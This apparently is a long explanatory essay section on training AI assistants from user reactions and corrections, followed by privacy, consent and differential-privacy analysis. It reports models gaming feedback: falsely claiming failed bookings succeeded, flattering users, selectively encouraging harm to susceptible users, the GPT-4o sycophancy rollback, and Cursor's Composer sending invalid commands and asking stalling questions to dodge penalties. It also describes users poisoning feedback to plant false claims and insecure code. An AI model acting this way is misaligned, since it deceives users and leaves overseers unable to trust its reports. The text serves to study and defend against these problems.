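Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on real users' replies but tested on benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues' personal-assistant results come entirely from simulated users. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) have come closest so far to a test in real use. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, they used logs from Jingyan, the shopping assistant of the Chinese retailer JD.com. They collected 8,249 turns from about 6,000 shoppers, and each turn had a reply or outcome that suggested how the assistant should have answered.

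A language model sorted the replies by type and wrote a short explanation of each complaint. The teacher received the old answer, the shopper's reply, the type and the explanation, while the student received only the information the assistant had at the time. The student wrote a new answer, the teacher scored its tokens, and training moved the student towards the teacher. On turns set aside for testing, another language model judged whether the new answer addressed the shopper's reply.

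| Kind of reply | Test turns | Resolved before training | Resolved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing out that the answer broke a stated requirement | 65 | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Adding a requirement the assistant could have inferred | 525 | 46.1% | 53.1% |
| Rejecting the answer without saying why | 205 | 78.0% | 80.5% |
| Comparing products | 17 | 35.3% | 58.8% |
| All | 812 | 54.4% | 60.1% |

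The improvement came to 46 turns, and 37 of them involved requirements the assistant could have inferred, for example from the shopper's profile. A general chatbot often has no such profile. Turns where the shopper pointed out a broken requirement didn't improve, although there were only 65 of them. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on purchases first and then on the replies. It resolved 56.9% of those 65 turns and 60.2% of all turns.

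Purchases are a better guide to what shoppers wanted than a language model's judgment, and by that measure, training on replies alone made little difference. The share of sessions in which the assistant's top ten recommendations included the product the shopper bought went from 61.0% to 59.6%. Training on purchases raised it to 85.7%, and training on replies after that raised it to 89.1%. All of these tests used old logs, so they don't show whether shoppers would have been happier with the trained assistant.

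One published example shows why a live test is needed. A shopper asked for outfits that could arrive the same day, and the assistant offered sets it marked for next-day delivery. The shopper left without replying or buying anything, which the researchers treated as a complete rejection. After training, the assistant recommended what appear to be two of the same sets, now with a note about 30-minute delivery, and the judge marked the problem as resolved. The published exchange gives no sign that either set could have arrived sooner.

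## How the signal can be gamed by models and by users

If the shopper had believed the note about 30-minute delivery, she might have thanked the assistant and placed an order. Training on her reaction would then have rewarded the note whether or not it was true. This kind of training reinforces answers that users respond well to, but users can respond only to what they notice. Reactions can therefore improve either because the assistant understands requests better or because it gives users less to object to.

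Researchers call the second outcome gaming or reward hacking, meaning that the score rises without any benefit to the user. It doesn't require an intention to deceive. A model's answers vary, some of them happen to avoid complaints, and training makes answers like those more common. Several habits could spread in this way:

| What the assistant does | Why it draws fewer corrections |
|---|---|
| Gives vague answers | "It depends on your needs" is too indefinite to be wrong |
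| Flatters the user or agrees with her | She is less inclined to object to an answer that praises her plan |
| Hides an error | She can't object to a fault she doesn't see |
| Reports success falsely | She moves on, believing that the job is done |
| Puts the work off with questions | She has no work to criticise yet |

### When hiding an error scores higher

Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the airline's system returns an error that the user can't see. The developer scores thanks as +1 and a complaint as −1. Suppose also that most users are annoyed when the assistant reports the failure, and that only a few notice during the conversation when it falsely claims to have booked the flight.

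| What the assistant writes | Users who thank it | Users who complain | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The booking failed. Please try again later." | 30% | 70% | −0.4 |
| "Your flight is booked." | 90% | 10% | +0.8 |

If a share *p* of users complain about the honest report and a share *q* detect the false one, the average scores are 1 − 2*p* and 1 − 2*q*. The false report scores higher whenever *q* is smaller than *p*. Punishing discovered lies more heavily helps only if the penalty is very large. Here, a complaint about a false booking would have to count more than 13 times as much as an ordinary complaint for the honest report to score higher.

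Methods that learn from the wording of the user's reply have the same weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that their method serves the user's hidden reward, but her reply can reflect only what she knows when she writes it. If she replies "Great, thanks!" about a flight that doesn't exist, her reply contains no correction to learn from.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a similar situation by training models, mainly the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in four kinds of conversation. In one, a user asks for a booking and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. In the others, users ask about politics, ask whether to try something risky such as gambling, or tell a chatbot therapist about a harmful habit.

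Each round of training had three steps:

1. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.
2. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had drawn a thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth as if they had drawn a thumbs-down.
3. They retrained the model on these with KTO, the method for unpaired praise and complaints, and started again with the new version.

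At first, the model behaved well in most of these conversations, but it changed within a few rounds. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In the role of a therapist, it encouraged people to act on their urges. In one published example, it praised a pharmacist's plan to steal and sell medication. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

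In those runs, every simulated user could respond well to bad answers. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement, while the other 98% preferred sound advice. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and appropriate answers to nearly everyone else. This behaviour earns the highest average score because each group gets the answers it rates well. A developer reading 100 random conversations would find only about two harmful ones on average.

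At first the model could recognise susceptible users from notes that described them as gullible, but it didn't need such an obvious cue. In another version, half the users were susceptible, and the only cue was that they liked red while the rest liked blue. The model learned to use this difference. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the two groups, the model had to rely on how the conversation went. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

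### Safeguards that failed in the simulation

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to each round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. However, they improved the model's scores on safety tests, which made it look safer than it was.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several prompts, and none worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. GPT-4o-mini missed many of these attempts, even though it could see the failed tool calls and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. In the political and therapy conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model learned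 harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Published tests of sycophancy and toxicity often gave the trained models about the same scores as the original model. When only 2% of users were susceptible, any difference in scores disappeared. Asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem either, because it nearly always presented its harmful advice as good for the user.

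These results show that such behaviour can develop, but not how often it would. The booking tool always failed, and its error message told the assistant not to suggest a booking afterwards. Some simulated users had better experiences after taking harmful advice, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. Their experiments involved no real users, but they cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about whether answers were correct.

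### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and started restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

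The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the assistant's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so it can't show how much they contributed.

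OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the expert testers' impressions and the favourable figures, and it released the update.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. The developers had rewarded the model for answers that users rated highly, then checked whether users rated its answers highly. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both the training and the trial.

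OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when trials with users look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first post about the rollback, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

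### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta ran a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' heart reactions. They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which answers would get a heart. They combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, then randomly assigned users to the three versions.

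| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so training on hearts taught the model to say goodbye. With the largest weight on hearts, the model sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to users who were still typing. Both trained versions also ended about half as many answers with a follow-up question.

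The goodbyes were easy to notice, but they probably explain little of the increase in hearts. Hearts are rare, so a 28% rise means about 280 more per million answers. The version with the largest weight also wrote about 21,000 more answers containing "bye" per million. In the training data, such answers were twice as likely as average to get a heart. At that rate, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues describe, which is harder to recognise as gaming. Some users may have liked the tone, but the model's helpfulness score fell at the same time.

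The reward model also seemed poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. A confident, friendly mistake could therefore score as well as a correct answer, and users' heart reactions would not reveal the error.

### Gaming in a coding assistant

The company behind the code editor Cursor has been training its models on users' live reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes learning from the code suggestions that programmers accept and reject, in a system that handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, extends the approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. The company collects reactions, retrains the model, tests it and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

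Composer learned to game the reward in at least two ways. At first, the developers threw away examples in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool. Composer began sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. The developers fixed this by scoring invalid commands as failures.

Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made. An edit with a 30% chance of earning +1 and a 70% chance of −1 scores −0.4 on average, whereas asking a question scores 0. Composer started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, and it edited less and less. The developers noticed the decline and changed the reward. This case complicates the advice that assistants should ask more questions, because the number of questions doesn't show whether the assistant needed the answers.

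Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make gaming harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish a job will complain, so each attempt to cheat produces a bug report. This argument works well for faults that users can see, but not for the false reports of success that coding agents sometimes make.

The company's comparison of versions is more encouraging, with dissatisfied follow-up messages down 3.13% and edits that stayed in users' code up 2.28%. The edits are more convincing evidence, because hiding mistakes could reduce complaints without making the code more useful. But programmers may keep faulty code until something breaks, and the company gives no margins of error for these small changes.

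### Users who steer the training

Users can also distort the signal on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a user with only ordinary access could use persistent feedback to plant false claims in small open models and lead them to write insecure code, and that a few hundred ratings could be enough. These results challenge developers' common assumption that a few malicious ratings would make little difference among many honest ones.

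Honest ratings did little to weaken the effect. Before training, the model chose a false piece of financial news over the true alternative 34% of the time. After training on 100 malicious ratings and 10,000 honest ones, it chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the honest ratings don't help because they concern other topics. If only one user has rated answers about a particular company, all the evidence about that company comes from that user, even if thousands of people have rated recipes and cover letters.

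General tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the models did about as well as before on a short version of a standard knowledge test.

The effect was much weaker when the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing between two. In most of the experiments, invented facts and false news didn't appear in these answers, but they appeared in 16% when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious. The insecure coding habit was an exception and appeared in 60% of programming answers. Results also depended on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the planted claims only 11% of the time, compared with 51% and 65% with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable.

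Commercial services may have protections that these experiments lacked. The study also used ratings rather than written corrections, which might be easier or harder to exploit. Developers can check a written correction, but a false one that sounds reasonable could teach the model more than a thumbs-down does.

Users can weaken an assistant's safeguards without coordinating, for example by praising answers to jailbreak prompts. At Meta, the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Han and colleagues tried removing such examples from its training data, but this helped only slightly. They relied on the separate safety reward instead, although the safety score still fell in both versions trained on hearts.

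### Checking reactions and limiting each user's influence

Where outside checks are available, they remove the incentive to lie. In the flight example, the developer could compare what the assistant said with the airline's records. If she checked every conversation and scored each false report −1, an honest report would score higher, at −0.4. If she could check only one conversation in ten, false reports would still score higher unless the penalty were more than 11 times as large.

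Cursor's fix for broken commands worked this way, because a computer can tell whether a command is valid. An LLM judge is a less reliable substitute, as the booking experiment showed. Some answers can't be checked at all, such as advice on whether to leave a job.

To limit malicious feedback, a developer could cap how many reactions she uses from each person. With a cap of five, only five of a user's 200 ratings would count, but 40 people working together could still get 200 through. She could also wait until many unrelated users had made the same correction, but she would then ignore an expert who was the first to notice an error. None of the studies above tested these safeguards. The safeguards also wouldn't prevent the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, because each susceptible user could be a real person giving only a few ratings.

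### Staying close to the old model

The penalty that keeps a model near its starting policy in RLHF can also slow gaming. If β is the strength of the penalty and π₀ is the starting policy, or reference model, the best policy for the reward minus the penalty is

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β).

In the flight example, the false report had an advantage of 1.2 points over the honest one. Suppose the reference model always gave one of these two reports after a failed booking, and gave the false one 1% of the time. Training to the best policy would raise that rate to about 3% with β at 1, to 10% with β at 0.5, and to over 99.9% with β at 0.1.

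A strong penalty therefore limits lying, but it holds back improvements just as much. A better answer that users preferred by the same 1.2 points would spread at exactly the same rate. The penalty is useful because it gives developers time to notice a problem, but they still have to work out which changes are bad. The experiments are consistent with this. Meta used such a penalty and its model still produced the goodbyes, while KTO, which compares the model with a reference version, didn't prevent the harmful behaviour in the booking and therapy conversations.

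Lowering the weight on user reactions can also limit the damage. Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes when they reduced the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1, but they also lost most of the increase in hearts. They suggest rewarding hearts only for answers that also score well on helpfulness, which might have stopped the goodbyes, but they haven't tested this.

### Testing before release

OpenAI's experience is a good reason to test for sycophancy separately, since the usual tests and a trial with users both missed it. But the tests have to resemble the situations where the behaviour occurs. Williams and colleagues tested for sycophancy with quiz questions and requests for comments on arguments or poems, so their tests could easily miss a therapy chatbot that gave bad advice only to certain people.

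Newer tests cover a wider range of behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which people in Britain, the United States and India talked to a model about public policy, money or health. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. Measuring both helps because a model may try to manipulate people and fail, or change their minds by legitimate means.

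A test can still miss behaviour aimed at a small minority. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. Developers therefore need to include real or simulated users who seem especially trusting or distressed. Even then, the model may respond to a cue that nobody thought to test, such as the favourite colour in the simulation.

### Waiting for the outcome

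A developer could also delay the reward until the user has found out whether the answer was good. If the assistant's score depended on what the traveller said at the airport, nearly every false booking would count against it. Cursor's measure of which edits survive works this way, although the company says it usually gets feedback within an hour. The company expects agents to take on longer tasks, after which users will be able to judge a finished result.

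Delayed feedback doesn't reveal every kind of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Users rated conversations with this potential more highly than average. Ratings fell when users had come to regret acting on what they were told, but not when they had adopted false beliefs. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief were also more common (0.048% of conversations) than signs of a distorted action (0.018%). Both figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking an assistant's advice may never go back to tell it.

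Delayed outcomes also arrive too late for fast training, so a company can't easily have both quick updates and reliable feedback. If it releases a new version every five hours, a reaction that takes a week to arrive is about a model more than 30 versions old. Jackson and colleagues say that training on an older model's answers is harder and more likely to push a behaviour too far.

Some delayed measures can also be gamed. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return the following week. People may return because the assistant was useful, but they may also return because it flatters them or they have come to depend on it.

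### Whether the defences are enough

The companies' experience somewhat supports the view that these defences are enough. Cursor's developers found and fixed both of Composer's tricks. OpenAI began reversing its update within four days. Meta reduced the gaming by changing one weight. Most of the planted facts did not appear when models wrote freely, and the worst behaviour came from a simulation designed to reward deception. A developer who combined several defences and watched the results closely would be better protected than one who relied on only one.

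But this argument relies on cases that people noticed. Users complained about the flattery, and engineers could see that Composer was making fewer edits. If an assistant became better at hiding its mistakes, the developer would see fewer corrections and more thanks, and a trial with users would favour the new version. Monitoring users' reactions closely would make her more confident, wrongly, that the assistant had improved.

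The defences therefore look strongest for work the developer can check herself, such as bookings and code with good tests. They look much weaker for personal advice, where people may be pleased with a harmful answer for a long time and the developer has no record of what the assistant should have said.

When an assistant's work can be checked, developers could measure hidden failures by causing them. A developer might make the booking tool fail in 1,000 test conversations with each new version and count how often the assistant says the booking succeeded. A rise from 1% to 3% would be very unlikely by chance, and she could detect it without any user complaints. The conversations would have to look like real ones and include users who seem easily persuaded, since a model could learn to mislead only them.

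## Privacy and consent

To judge whether a correction is sound, a developer often has to read more of the conversation or check the correction against records such as bookings and purchases. Each extra check gives the developer more of the user's private information to protect. Corrections carry a particular risk because people often clear up a misunderstanding by adding context they had left out, which may itself be private.

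The corrections that help most in training are often the ones that people would least like a company to keep. Suppose the user who asked for an introduction for Dr Patel gets a competent speech about her research and replies, "No, this is her first talk since her cancer treatment, so make it a welcome back." The assistant needs that information to write a good speech, but the developer now has a medical fact about a named person who took no part in the conversation and never agreed to its use. A reply of "That's wrong" would have revealed nothing about Dr Patel but taught the assistant very little. Tools that draw out fuller feedback, such as FeedbackGPT, may also draw out more private details.

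### What chat logs contain

WildChat's users had to agree twice to the collection and release of their chats, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The dataset's creators also removed identifiers, scrambled the IP addresses before publishing them, and gave locations no more specific than a state. *WildChat* (2024) claims that these steps make it infeasible to trace a conversation back to a person.

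In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran another detector over a sample of the English conversations and still found names, organisations or other identifiers in more than 70% of queries. That figure overstates the exposure, since some of the names may belong to characters in stories and the detector sometimes mistook code for web addresses. But they also found a real passport number and access tokens for online services. Almost 15% of the queries touched on sensitive subjects such as drug use or sexual preferences, which a search for identifiers can easily miss. The researchers told WildChat's creators, who took steps to remove the information but presumably couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

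WildChat may have attracted unusually sensitive requests, because people could use it without an account. Complete histories from ordinary ChatGPT accounts are better evidence of what users usually share. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their histories. A language model flagged 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. About a quarter of the flagged messages concerned jobs or education, and 1.9%, or roughly 8,000, contained account credentials.

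On average, 52% of a person's disclosures came in the first half of their chat history, so people keep revealing things long after their first few chats. Neither study counted corrections separately. A reasonable guess is that corrections reveal more than other messages, and researchers could test this by comparing each correction with the request it corrects.

Removing users' explicit statements about themselves doesn't remove everything a reader could infer. Zaman and Garimella dropped the messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then asked a language model to guess some of these facts from the rest. It scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The country score may overstate the model's ability, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the researchers also removed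 place names, and anyone who writes in Portuguese is probably the Brazilian in this group. For gender, the model recognised only half of the women, often because it took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. Using these guesses to target users would therefore expose private facts about some people, while others would be targeted on the basis of wrong guesses.

### What the companies' terms allow

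King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, but generally not on business customers' chats. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Only Microsoft said that it stripped identifying details from users' chats before training. The rules were hard to find, and the researchers had to read six documents to work out OpenAI's.

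The companies' current terms include OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. For Meta, the table uses King and colleagues' findings from 2025, and Meta may have changed its terms since then.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on consumers' chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user allows it | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Yes, with no clear way to opt out |
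| Keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training; up to 30 days after deletion | 18 months, unless the user changes the period | As long as Meta says it needs them |
| Reviews chats | Authorised staff and contractors may read them for support, security and legal reasons, and to improve models unless the user has opted out | May analyse chats that its systems flag for safety review | Staff and contractors read some of them | Contract workers have read transcripts |

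These periods have exceptions. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* allows the company to keep a deleted chat longer if it has already separated the chat from the user's account or has security or legal reasons to keep it. Google keeps chats that reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. The reviewers also suggest better answers, which Google uses to improve its models, so a person may do the rewriting that other developers assign to a language model.

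Anthropic's terms have changed most since May 2025. Until that autumn, it trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, but King and colleagues describe it as a switch to training by default. The change and the five-year retention period took effect on 8 October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

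King and colleagues wrote that Google offered no clear way to opt out, although they listed one in their own table. Google now tells users to turn off Keep Activity to opt out. Even then, it may use their chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

OpenAI may train on sessions from personal accounts in its Daybreak programme, which supports sensitive cybersecurity work, even if the user has opted out. It lets parents control whether it trains on chats from a linked teenager's account, a subject that King and colleagues found its policies didn't address.

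### What a feedback button sends

If a user has opted out of training, the setting generally covers any corrections she types, because they are part of the chat. If she presses thumbs-down, she may release the whole conversation:

- **OpenAI** may train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.
- **Anthropic** stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company first separates the feedback from the user's ID and doesn't combine it with her other chats.
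- **Google** collects the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Trained reviewers read the feedback and the associated conversations, and Google keeps them for up to three years, disconnected from her account.

King and colleagues found nothing specific about training on feedback in Meta's policies.

Google's rule seems the broadest. Someone who asks about a lump in the morning and gives a recipe a poor rating in the evening could send Google both chats. For a user who has opted out, pressing the feedback button therefore gives the developer a less precise complaint than typing a correction would, with a greater loss of privacy.

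Explicit feedback gives the developer a chance to ask permission, which she doesn't get when she searches logs for corrections. But users who click thumbs-down to judge an answer may not realise that they are also sharing the conversation around it. A developer could show users the exact passage that would be shared and let them delete parts of it. Fewer people would then finish giving feedback, and those who did might not be typical users.

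### How a private fact could enter the weights

If a developer trains on the correction about Dr Patel, the model might later mention her cancer to a stranger. Kleine Buening and colleagues' tests wouldn't show whether a model repeats users' secrets, so the comparison below is inferred from how the methods work rather than measured.

Training on rewritten answers is the most direct way for private information to end up in a model's answers. The rewriting model might produce "Please welcome back Dr Patel, who recovered from cancer this year." Training on this sentence as the answer to the original request teaches the model to mention the diagnosis whenever someone asks for an introduction for Dr Patel.

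In token-level self-distillation, the correction appears only in the teacher's context, and the model re-scores an old answer that never mentioned cancer. Suppose that after "Dr Patel, who" the ordinary model gives "recovered" a probability of 0.01%, while the teacher gives it 10% and keeps the other words in their old proportions. With the same learning rate, fine-tuning on the rewrite would raise the word's score, before conversion to a probability, about 1,400 times as much:

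- fine-tuning on the rewrite: 1 − 0.0001 ≈ 1
- self-distillation: 0.0001 × [log(0.10/0.0001) + 0.10] ≈ 0.0007

The 0.10 is the KL divergence between the two distributions. Self-distillation has so little effect because its loss weights each word by the probability that the student would generate it, and a surprising private fact is, almost by definition, something the student is unlikely to generate.

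The protection is weaker when the fact is already in an answer. If the assistant guesses that Dr Patel has been ill and the user confirms it, training can reinforce the guess directly. Long conversations create another risk, because Kleine Buening and colleagues give the model only the last five messages before each answer. If the user mentioned the cancer ten messages ago and the assistant repeats it now, the model may learn to produce the fact without the message it came from.

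In Wang and colleagues' OpenClaw-RL, the judge might turn the correction into the hint "write a warm welcome back", which leaves out the diagnosis, or it might copy the diagnosis into the hint. Even if the hint includes the diagnosis, it adjusts only the probabilities of the student's four most likely words at each point, so it would usually not directly change the probability of "cancer". But the developer may still have the private fact in stored conversations and hints, regardless of what happens to the weights.

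Models can absorb facts in roughly this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers deliberately used related methods to store facts in a model's weights. To measure accidental absorption, a developer could plant 1,000 invented facts in follow-up messages, train one model with each method, and repeat the original requests. The developer would then check whether each model was more likely to produce the planted facts than similar invented facts that were not in its training data.

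Prevention matters because users can't easily withdraw information they have shared. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that opting out stops future training on users' stored chats but doesn't remove their data from models that Anthropic has already trained or started training.

### Confusion in a voice or a face

An assistant with a microphone or camera could try to detect the frowns and hesitations that typed chats lose, but a user who frowns may be confused by the answer or thinking about something else. She also hasn't chosen to share the frown with the assistant, the way she chooses to send a message.

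Google saves audio and video from Gemini Live in a user's activity if Keep Activity is on, but by default doesn't use them to improve its services. OpenAI has a separate setting for whether voice conversations are used for training.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025 and makes no exception for people who consent. The Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, and the European Commission's guidelines apply that limit to the ban. The ban therefore covers a program that infers annoyance from an employee's face or voice, but not one that detects it in the text "I told you not to".

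Confusion is a less certain case because the Act's examples of emotions include surprise, embarrassment and satisfaction, but not confusion. The list is open-ended, however, and the Commission's guidelines treat inferring students' interest and attention as a banned use of emotion recognition. A company would take a considerable legal risk by selling schools an AI tutor that monitors pupils' faces for confusion. The tutor could instead ask pupils whether they understood.

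### Safeguards before training

The simplest safeguard is to use only conversations that people chose to donate. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who trained models on WildChat, say that learning from users requires transparency, consent and governance. But donors aren't typical users, and they can't consent on behalf of people they mention, such as Dr Patel. They may also have forgotten what they wrote months earlier.

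Developers can also remove identifiers, and OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data. Removal misses some details and can also destroy the correction. If a user writes "I meant Dr Patel, not Dr Patil", a program that replaces both names with "[name]" removes the difference the assistant could have learned from.

On-device learning keeps conversations on the user's phone or computer and adjusts a small part of the model there. The device can also send a summary of the adjustments to the developer, who combines it with summaries from other users. Training this way uses the device's memory and battery, and the adjustments can reveal something about the text. It also makes false corrections harder to catch, because the developer can't read the conversation and check it against a reference work. An assistant that runs on a personal computer may still be trained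 elsewhere. OpenClaw-RL, for example, streams users' conversations to a server for training.

### Counting corrections with differential privacy

A developer who only wants to monitor an assistant can publish totals and leave the messages out. Totals can still give people away, since two counts taken before and after one person joins a group reveal her answer. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. It guarantees that, for any possible set of published results *S* and any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data,

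P(result in *S* | *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(result in *S* | *D*′).

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, changing one person's data can make a published result at most 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose 900 of 10,000 users corrected the assistant last month, and the developer counts each user once, however many corrections she made. One person can then change the total by at most 1. The developer draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. It needs a scale of

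(largest change one person can make) / ε = 1/1 = 1.

The chance that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is e^−*t*, which is 5% for *t* = 3. So about 95% of the time, the published count will be between 897 and 903, and the rate between 8.97% and 9.03%. The noise in the rate has a standard deviation of 0.014 percentage points. If the developer treats these users as a random sample of all users, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.29 points, roughly 20 times as large. Errors in the program that detects corrections could easily be even larger.

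The developer would need to add more noise to publish more detailed statistics with the same privacy. If she counted up to 20 corrections per user, the noise would need a scale of 20. If she published the original count every week for a year and wanted ε = 1 for the whole year, the simplest method would need a scale of 52 each week. The noise in the weekly rate would then have a standard deviation of about 0.74 points, enough to hide many real changes. Rates for small groups are also less accurate. Even with a scale of 1, the noise in a rate based on 20 users has a standard deviation of about 7 points.

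The guarantee also covers only what the developer publishes. The developer still has the original chats, and staff, a hacker or a court may get access to them.

### Why private training costs more

A count is a single number, but training changes billions of numbers over thousands of steps, and each step can add private information to the model. The usual method limits the size of each user's contribution to a step, sums the contributions, and adds noise to every number in the total. Its guarantee is normally slightly weaker than the one for a count, because it allows a very small probability of exceeding the limit set by ε.

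Suppose a model has 4 billion parameters and each training step uses contributions from 10,000 people, each with a maximum length of 1. The sum of the contributions has a length of at most 10,000, even if they all point in the same direction. If the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 1, the total noise has a length of about √4,000,000,000, or 63,000. Most of it points in directions unrelated to what the users are teaching, so training can still work. But the developer needs many more users per step or has to train fewer parameters, and the computer has to measure and limit each person's contribution separately. A smaller ε or more steps requires more noise.

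Private training also limits what the model can learn from any one person, whether that is Dr Patel's diagnosis or an expert's correction of a mistake that nobody else has noticed. More computing power can't remove this limit. The developer may be able to teach the model the expert's correction by finding the same fact in a reference work and training on that instead of on the conversation.
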